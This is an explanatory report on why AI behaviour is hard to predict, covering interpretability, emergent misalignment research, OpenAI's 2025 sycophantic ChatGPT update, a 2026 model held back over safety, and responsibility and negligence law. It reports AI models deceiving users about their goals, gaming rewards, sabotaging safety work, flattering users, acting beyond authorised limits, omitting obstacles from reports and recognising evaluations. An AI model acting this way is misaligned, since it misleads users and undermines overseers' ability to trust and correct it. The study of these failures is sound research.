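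The main obstacle to understanding a model is that a single unit inside it usually responds to many unrelated things, because the model stores its concepts in overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They then check which texts activate each feature. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. This is better evidence of what the feature does than a correlation, because the researchers changed one part and saw the expected effect. Amodei said over 30 million features had been found in that model, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

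In March 2025 Anthropic traced how a smaller model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence of how it works. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

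Anthropic also tested whether interpretability tools can help find a problem that the investigators don't already know about. One team trained a model to have a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This is encouraging, but the successful teams knew that there was something to find. They also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

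Berti and colleagues apply a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025). To explain an ability, researchers should find a simple internal mechanism that accompanies it, show that interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour, and show that someone who knows the mechanism can predict the behaviour without looking at the individual weights. The theory of gases meets this last condition because people can use it without tracking individual molecules. Berti and colleagues think researchers are beginning to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested.

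Some critics doubt that more research of this kind will explain how language models work. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that, for spotting harmful requests, features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler statistical test on the model's internal activity, and the team then gave the method a lower priority. Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the attempt to reduce models to small mechanisms was misguided. A large model takes up about a terabyte, and they doubted that anyone could compress it into an explanation a person could grasp without losing what matters.

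Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right about a complete explanation, but a safety decision rarely needs one. An inspector who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users doesn't need to know how it adds numbers. The DeepMind result may even help her, because a simple test that works is useful whether or not it explains anything, as a drug trial is. But such a test, like a trial, covers only the kinds of deception that somebody has thought to include. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI systems could speed up interpretability research, but their worry, as Kraus reports, is that seeing a problem is not the same as being able to fix it.

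## Models trained to write insecure code: a surprise that was later partly explained

In February 2025 a group led by Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, reported that a language model they had trained to write insecure code had begun to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this odd result "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its makers did not intend, for instance by harming or deceiving its users. Other researchers soon explained part of the result, so the case is a good test of whether explaining a technology helps people to predict it.

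### Six thousand flawed programs

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the final account of the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 new examples. Each example paired an ordinary request for code with a program that had a security flaw and no warning about it. In one, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the program also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

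After the training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers intended. When they asked it eight questions on other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take, and told someone tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the rate was about 50 per cent.

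For comparison, the researchers also trained models on secure code, and these did not show the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not show it either if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to use in a computer security class. The flaws in the code alone therefore cannot have caused the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answer matters, because it is malicious to slip flawed code to a beginner but helpful to give it to a teacher who wants it.

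### Who had expected it?

The researchers had expected the model to learn only the narrow task. According to Quanta Magazine, the work grew out of experiments on self-knowledge in language models.

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed other researchers. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduces his description of the survey. Participants read a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each result would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The design was sensible because participants did not know which results were real. But Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, so it is only a rough measure.

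It is still better evidence than people's memories. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* notes that a number of people on Twitter claimed, after hearing the result, that they had expected it, and expresses doubt about most of these claims. De Zwart's advice to look for evidence from before the event applies to surprise as well as foresight.

*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* shows that the journal's referees also disagreed. One found the result "very surprising". Another thought it "readily explicable", because a 2024 study had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This referee suggested that training on bad code might simply have weakened refusal. Betley and colleagues replied that their models usually still refused harmful requests, while models trained to stop refusing did not show the same broad malice. This answers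 the objection well, and even if the referee had been right about the mechanism, nobody had used the 2024 study to forecast the result.

### The "toxic persona"

In June 2025 Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published the most detailed explanation so far, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect was not limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

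They then looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to split its activity into features:

1. They ran GPT-4o on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model. If *h* is the model's internal activity at some point and *d* is the direction that represents a feature, they replaced *h* with *h* + *sd*, where *s* sets the strength. A negative *s* suppresses the feature.
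4. They picked out the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, and read the texts that activated them.

The most powerful feature activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others activated on sarcasm. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic villain. When they suppressed it in the misaligned versions, most of the misalignment went away. They limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, because results from a badly damaged model would be weak evidence.

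One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such answers, and these characters behave badly in other ways too.

Evans gives a similar reason why the model does not simply become malicious about code and stay helpful otherwise. One can put it as a rule of probability:

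P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a model's training text makes a generally malicious character a hundred times as likely as one who is malicious only when writing Python. Both would write the insecure code, so the examples don't change that ratio. A helpful assistant would hardly ever write such code for an unsuspecting beginner, so the examples are strong evidence against a helpful assistant. But if the user wants flawed code for a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples are not evidence against one.

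This account fits the experiments well, but training adjusts weights and does not literally calculate these odds. Evans admits he has no full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

Other teams reached similar conclusions by other methods. Betley and colleagues cite researchers who found a "misalignment direction" in a model's activity and reduced the bad behaviour by removing that direction. Anthropic researchers found "persona vectors", which also raise or lower misalignment when added to a model's activity or subtracted from it.

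*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offered a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only learned to predict text. That evidence is weaker, since the model answered every question with code, and it was sometimes hard to tell a malicious answer from an insecure program.

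*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the text a model first learns from could protect it against later harmful fine-tuning. It compared four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI. The one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems behaved better at first, but after fine-tuning on bad advice, all four gave comparably extreme answers. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because a model can also learn bad characters from the many villains in novels and internet forums who are not AI systems. But knowing roughly where the bad characters came from did not immediately show how to stop models from adopting them.

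### From insecure code to learned cheating

One of the *Nature* referees objected that hardly anybody would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect in a more realistic setting. Companies train models to write software by giving them tasks and rewarding them when their code passes an automatic check. Some tasks in Anthropic's experiment had loopholes that let a model pass the check without doing the work. As a Claude model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to cheating.

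Evans reports that when a user asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. It also sometimes tried to sabotage the work when the researchers used it on the software for a real safety research project. However, Anthropic had made cheating more likely than usual by choosing tasks with known loopholes and telling the model about them.

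Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of misalignment. The training also made the model's toxic persona feature more active, which suggests that measuring this feature can detect problems that the standard questions miss.

### Replications and failures

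Many teams have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies a great deal. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite these rates of misaligned answers from a later study, which Betley and Evans helped to write:

| Subject of the harmful advice | Qwen3-32B (a smaller open model) | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Law | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |
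| Security | 14 per cent | 51 per cent |

Critics have a fair point that the original report made the effect look stronger than it was, though the effect is real. The doubtful referee pointed out that on 48 further questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on those questions, and that a model telling users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it happens only a few per cent of the time. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about one of the replications, complained that the headline results depended on hand-picked questions, or on asking for answers in a format like the training examples. Betley and colleagues had indeed found more misalignment when they asked for answers written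 as Python code.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Evans suggests that larger models are more susceptible to insecure code partly because a model can take the examples as a sign of malice only if it recognises the flaw and realises that the user doesn't know about it. But he thinks some of the variation between models remains unexplained.

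The same study found that models usually learned the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from one Qwen model, whose insecure coding kept improving after the misalignment appeared. The two teams may disagree only because they were willing to give up different amounts of performance.

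A single rate can also fail to show what kind of harm to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and found that models with the same score on the original eight questions could misbehave in quite different ways.

### Did the explanation help anyone predict?

By the standard Berti and colleagues apply to explanations of abilities, the persona explanation does well at identifying a mechanism and showing that interfering with it changes the behaviour, but its record on prediction is mixed.

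The idea that training changes a model's character did suggest a successful experiment. Evans and his colleagues reasoned that, if this was right, harmless examples might also produce a bad character. They fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts about Hitler's life and tastes, such as his liking for Wagner, without naming him. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the examples. Evans says that they "played around with things a bit" to make this work, so it was not a clean prediction.

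But the same group was surprised again when it trained a model to answer questions about birds using 19th-century names that have since been dropped. The model began to write as if it lived in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing outdated views about women. The group found this while investigating something else. The persona explanation makes sense of it afterwards, but the effect occurs in some models and not others, and the group does not know why.

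*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, an attempt to predict misalignment from the training data before training. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. A forecaster estimated the probability that a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular failure in a particular model. For the final test, the researchers held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, which gave 426 cases. Such an increase occurred in about 22 per cent of them.

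Their best forecaster uses an AI system to read samples of the dataset and score how strongly the examples push a model towards each failure. It takes the highest of these scores as a measure of the general push towards bad behaviour. This step comes from the persona explanation: if training brings out a generally bad character, the data can cause a failure without mentioning it. A fitted formula combines the scores with how often each failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. Of the scores, the formula relies almost entirely on the general one.

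The table shows how often each forecaster gave a higher risk to a case that had gone wrong than to one that had not. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The model that was about to be trained | 44.8 per cent |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 48 to 65 per cent |
| An open model trained on earlier results | 68.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same measurements as the formula | 78.5 per cent |
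| The formula | 80.1 per cent |

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the formula was right 69.7 per cent of the time. That is much better than chance, but not good enough to rely on. Suppose it were equally accurate on good and bad outcomes, and a company used it on 1,000 cases, of which 220 would go wrong. It would catch about 153 of those 220 and miss about 67. It would also raise about 236 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

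Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Models trained on the remaining conversations usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, AI classifiers often failed to spot coding answers that were deliberately worse than they could have been, and the forecasts only partly corrected this.

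The explanation made some prediction possible, though less than one might expect from the pictures of features inside the model. The forecaster uses the idea of a general bad character and learns from the results of earlier experiments, without examining the inside of the model it is judging. Chen and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, and only for failures they had already named. Someone designing such a test in 2024 would have had little reason to check whether training on insecure code leads to praise of Hitler.

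Looking inside a model can give early warning of misalignment, but only once training has begun. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when as few as 5 per cent were bad. The model's answers showed misalignment only when about a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. Wang and colleagues add that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

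### Undoing the damage

The researchers made the original surprising discovery in a laboratory and could discard the model, whereas doctors learned of thalidomide's harmful effects only after it had injured children.

The damage also seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, although that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to normal levels.

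Unintended misalignment has since appeared in models that companies were using. AI companies keep versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Evans says that Anthropic's versions had some malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had neither intended nor noticed. OpenAI's non-refusing version of GPT-4o sometimes suggested suicide to users who had not mentioned it. The public never had access to these models, but the companies use them when developing new ones.

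Later work by Evans's group also casts doubt on the easy repair. The group tried retraining misaligned models on good examples, diluting the bad examples with many good ones, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable in that setting, as in the computer security class example. After each method, the models passed ordinary tests but could still misbehave when a question resembled the original bad examples.

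One experiment trained a model on recipes, of which only those with fish or seafood contained poison. The model suggested freelance work when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. A tester who had not seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about the sea. Evans thinks that methods for looking inside models cannot yet find such a problem without behavioural testing, so for now testers have to try a very wide range of questions.

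## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: a known risk that testing missed

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update changed GPT-4o, the model that Evans's group had trained on insecure code, and made it agree with users far too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The BBC reported one user's claim that ChatGPT had praised them for stopping their medication.

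AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good postmortem of a computer outage. Nearly everything outsiders know about the causes comes from these accounts.

### How a reward for pleasing users changed the model

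OpenAI wanted the update to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, according to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company also wanted the model to make better use of users' feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

After a model has learned to predict text, further training makes it more likely to give answers that score highly on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

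An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could give a frank reply or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while signals that favour agreement give them 0.4 and 0.9. If those signals make up a share *w* of the total reward, the frank reply gets 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.4*w*.

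| Share of the reward that favours agreement | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply wins once *w* passes 0.375. Suppose two changes each add 0.2 to *w*. The frank reply still wins when an engineer tests either change alone, but it loses when both are combined. OpenAI described something similar, in that each change had looked beneficial individually.

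This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights of the signals or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
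| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported reason to stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

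None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The trial with users was particularly unlikely to catch the problem because it tested whether users liked a model that OpenAI had just trained partly on what users liked. A flattering model should do well in such a trial, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was not flattering people.

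The expert testers came closest to noticing the flattery. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and they did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Companies can easily treat results from a narrow test as evidence of wider safety, because test scores are easier to defend than a tester's feeling. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "evaluation deception", though it can happen without anyone deceiving anyone. But a company can't hold back every model that makes a tester uneasy, and OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well.

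OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched the early results over the weekend. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could act this fast partly because they still had the old model and partly because the flattery was obvious, whereas a model only slightly more agreeable than the old one might have stayed in use for months.

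### Researchers already knew that models flatter

In December 2022 Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants, two of them from OpenAI. They also found that when people compared pairs of answers, they were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. So researchers had published both the effect and a likely cause before the April 2025 update.

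OpenAI knew about the problem too. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The flattery was unintended, but OpenAI had anticipated that this kind of problem was possible. Nobody seems to have predicted that this particular update would make it so much worse.

The flattery was much less surprising than what Evans's group found in its experiments with insecure code. A tester at OpenAI in April 2025 had good reason to ask whether rewarding a model for pleasing people would make it flatter them, and could have tested this by giving the new version a few hundred bad business plans.

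### The model that OpenAI held back in 2026

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even if the problems were hard to measure and users in a trial liked the model. In September 2026 it blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model planned for October, because the model did badly in internal tests. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" either for staying within the limits of what users had authorised or for how it told users about the work it had done.

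Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping a model within its limits with letting it overcome obstacles. That may be part of the cause, since a model that has learned not to give up could also learn to treat a missing permission as another obstacle, but this is a guess. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had done worse in two safety tests. The report did not name the tests, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

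This time OpenAI got a warning from testing before the public had the model, and acted on it. The company had other reasons to be careful, including an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents it was evaluating acted against outside systems without authorisation. It is therefore unclear from this one decision whether the promise of 2025, the incident or attention from politicians mattered most.

OpenAI said in September that it would investigate why GPT-6.1 had got worse, but it does not appear to have published an explanation. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the September reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 but gives no cause. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from OpenAI's safety report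 on the successor. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last public version, but it still had a problem with reporting and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

According to the same safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed because nobody had tested for flattery, but a later model could have a fault and still pass a test for it. thezvi also wanted OpenAI to be more curious about why some scores had fallen. An explanation could show whether the company had removed the cause of a fault or only made it harder to see.

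### Matthias's responsibility gap

OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". The makers of some other technologies have used the word "unintended" to excuse themselves, but OpenAI did not. Some philosophers, however, doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does.

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument for this doubt in his 2004 article "The Responsibility Gap". It goes roughly like this:

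1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and this requires them to know how it will behave.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict how it will behave once it has learned from experience.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible either.

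Matthias thought that makers had been losing control of their machines in stages, leaving nobody to blame for the machines' mistakes. A programmer who writes every rule can find the faulty one, but nobody can do that with the weights of a neural network. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error while people use it will make mistakes as part of its normal operation. He saw only two options, to stop using such machines or to accept this gap in responsibility, and he considered the first unrealistic.

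The first step is weak, because people are often responsible for things they could not predict in detail. Someone who lets a lion out of its cage is responsible if it bites someone, even though he could not have known whom it would bite. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a company that cannot predict what its model will do knows that it can't, and is responsible for choosing to release the model anyway. OpenAI's staff could not have calculated what their mixture of reward signals would do, but they could have tested for flattery or listened to the testers.

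This reply works less well when nobody could have imagined the harm. If a company tests a model thoroughly and the model then causes harm that no expert would have thought to look for, releasing it may have been reasonable. One can then blame the company only for taking a risk, and perhaps not even for that. If two companies release equally unpredictable models and only one model hurts somebody, it is hard to say that the unlucky company behaved worse, though most people would blame it more.

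In 2007, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a further problem with autonomous weapons. An officer who sends out such a weapon accepts the risk that it will hit the wrong target. But Sparrow thought that the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, the option Matthias had dismissed.

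### Giving someone the job

Another reply is that responsibility does not have to depend on prediction, because people can attach it to a role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that a captain is responsible for the safety of his ship. He has this duty before anything goes wrong, and he has to account for an accident even if he did not cause it. A company can likewise appoint someone to answer for a model. The philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap depends on the arrangements people make, not on the technology.

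Kasneci and Kasneci propose that a company name people responsible for the whole system and set in advance the failures that will stop a release or force a withdrawal. They also propose that it check whether its reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to change a decision. If reviewers lack these, they call the arrangement "fictional human oversight". The expert testers of April 2025 had the time and skill to notice that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores than to their unease.

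Roles are harder to assign when different companies make the model, build it into a product and run the product. OpenAI did all three, so that difficulty did not arise here. Another danger is that the operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for faults that its designers built in and that the operator had no power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

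A person's role determines whether they have to explain, apologise and put things right, but it does not show that they did anything wrong. Matthias could therefore accept the arrangement and still say that nobody deserves blame. For most practical purposes, whether anybody deserves blame matters less than he suggests, because users of a chatbot mainly need somebody who has to fix it and who knows before the release that this is their job.

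### What "reasonably foreseeable" means in negligence law

Courts have long had to decide when people should pay for harm they did not intend. In England and other countries with a common-law tradition, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Foreseeability matters at three points:

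- It helps to decide who is owed a duty. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. The House of Lords held that people must take care to avoid acts which they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure those closely affected by them, so a manufacturer can owe a duty to customers it has never met.
- It helps to decide how much care is enough. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the club did not have to pay, because the risk was foreseeable but very small.
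- It limits which harms the defendant must pay for. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough.

The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a company cannot avoid liability by saying that it never thought about the risk. A claimant cannot rely on hindsight either. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic after disinfectant seeped into it through invisible cracks in the glass. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Lord Justice Denning. The patients lost their case because doctors in 1947 did not know that disinfectant could get in this way.

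The American judge Learned Hand put the question of how much care is enough into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss is $500,000, so a careful company runs the test. Real cases seldom come with such figures, but even a slight risk can count if avoiding it is cheap. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), a shipping company had to pay for a fire after its crew let oil escape into Sydney Harbour. Fire was unlikely, but a competent ship's engineer would have known it was possible, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

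On this approach, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that flattery was unforeseeable, because it had discussed the risk, researchers had published the cause, and a test would have taken little effort. Under *Hughes*, it would probably not help to argue that nobody could have foreseen the exact combination of reward signals, since negligence law does not require the defendant to have understood the mechanism.

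A claimant would have more trouble with the other parts of the case. Courts do not usually award damages for bad advice that did no harm, or for ordinary distress. Someone who became seriously ill would have to show that the update caused the illness, which would be hard because it was in use for only a few days and earlier versions could also flatter people. Press reports of people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode. Such reports are a reason to take the harm seriously, but they do not establish what caused it in any one person.

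Some laws make producers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the producers were careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does this for software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Foreseeability still matters, though, because a producer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence.

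### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is meant to make companies consider foreseeable harm before anyone sues them. Article 3 defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that does not fit this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells exam-marking software on condition that teachers check every mark can easily foresee that a tired teacher will skip some.

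The terms matter most for "high-risk" systems. A July 2026 law postponed the main duties for these systems to the dates below.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(12) and 3(13) | Defines the two terms | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14, for sensitive uses such as hiring and marking exams | Providers must look for risks in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, warn about them and make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 |
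| The same articles, for AI in products such as toys and lifts | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |

These duties would not have covered the flattering update, even if they had already been in force. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and a system usually counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses or builds it into a listed product. The episode wasn't a case of misuse either, since people were using ChatGPT normally and the fault was in its replies. ChatGPT's intended purpose was also vague. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

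Under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the Act requires providers to test their models and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, including GPT-4o, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 3(65) defines these risks partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on areas such as public health and safety. Because the definition includes "actual" effects, large-scale harm that has already happened can count even if nobody could have foreseen it.

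## What to do when neither test is met: the rival answers

The law can make a company pay for foreseeable harm, but somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead with a technology that nobody can predict or explain. Philosophers, computer scientists and the head of an AI company have given different answers. They disagree mainly about whether people will get a second chance after a mistake.

### Jonas: give the worse forecast priority

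Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Modern technology can affect the whole planet and people not yet born, and some of its effects are permanent.
2. People's power to act has outgrown their ability to predict the results.
3. People may gamble with their own lives, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, however large the possible gain.
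4. So where humanity's survival is at stake, a forecast of disaster should count for more than a forecast of benefit.

The third premise matters most. Jonas rejects even a tiny chance of extinction, however large the gain, because future people cannot agree to the risk and humanity can live without the gain. An economist who multiplies each outcome by its probability might accept that risk if the gain were large enough. Jonas allows a political leader to risk a great deal to prevent something terrible, but not merely to make life better.

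Critics object that anybody can imagine a catastrophe, so the rule could stop any project. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that there are usually risks on both sides, so strict precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. In 1942 American physicists had to weigh Teller's fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the air against their fear that Germany would build one first.

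In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered by limiting when such a rule applies. On his account, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. They should also consider only realistic outcomes. Teller's worry was realistic in July 1942, because he could name a reaction that would release energy, but it became much less realistic once physicists had done the calculation.

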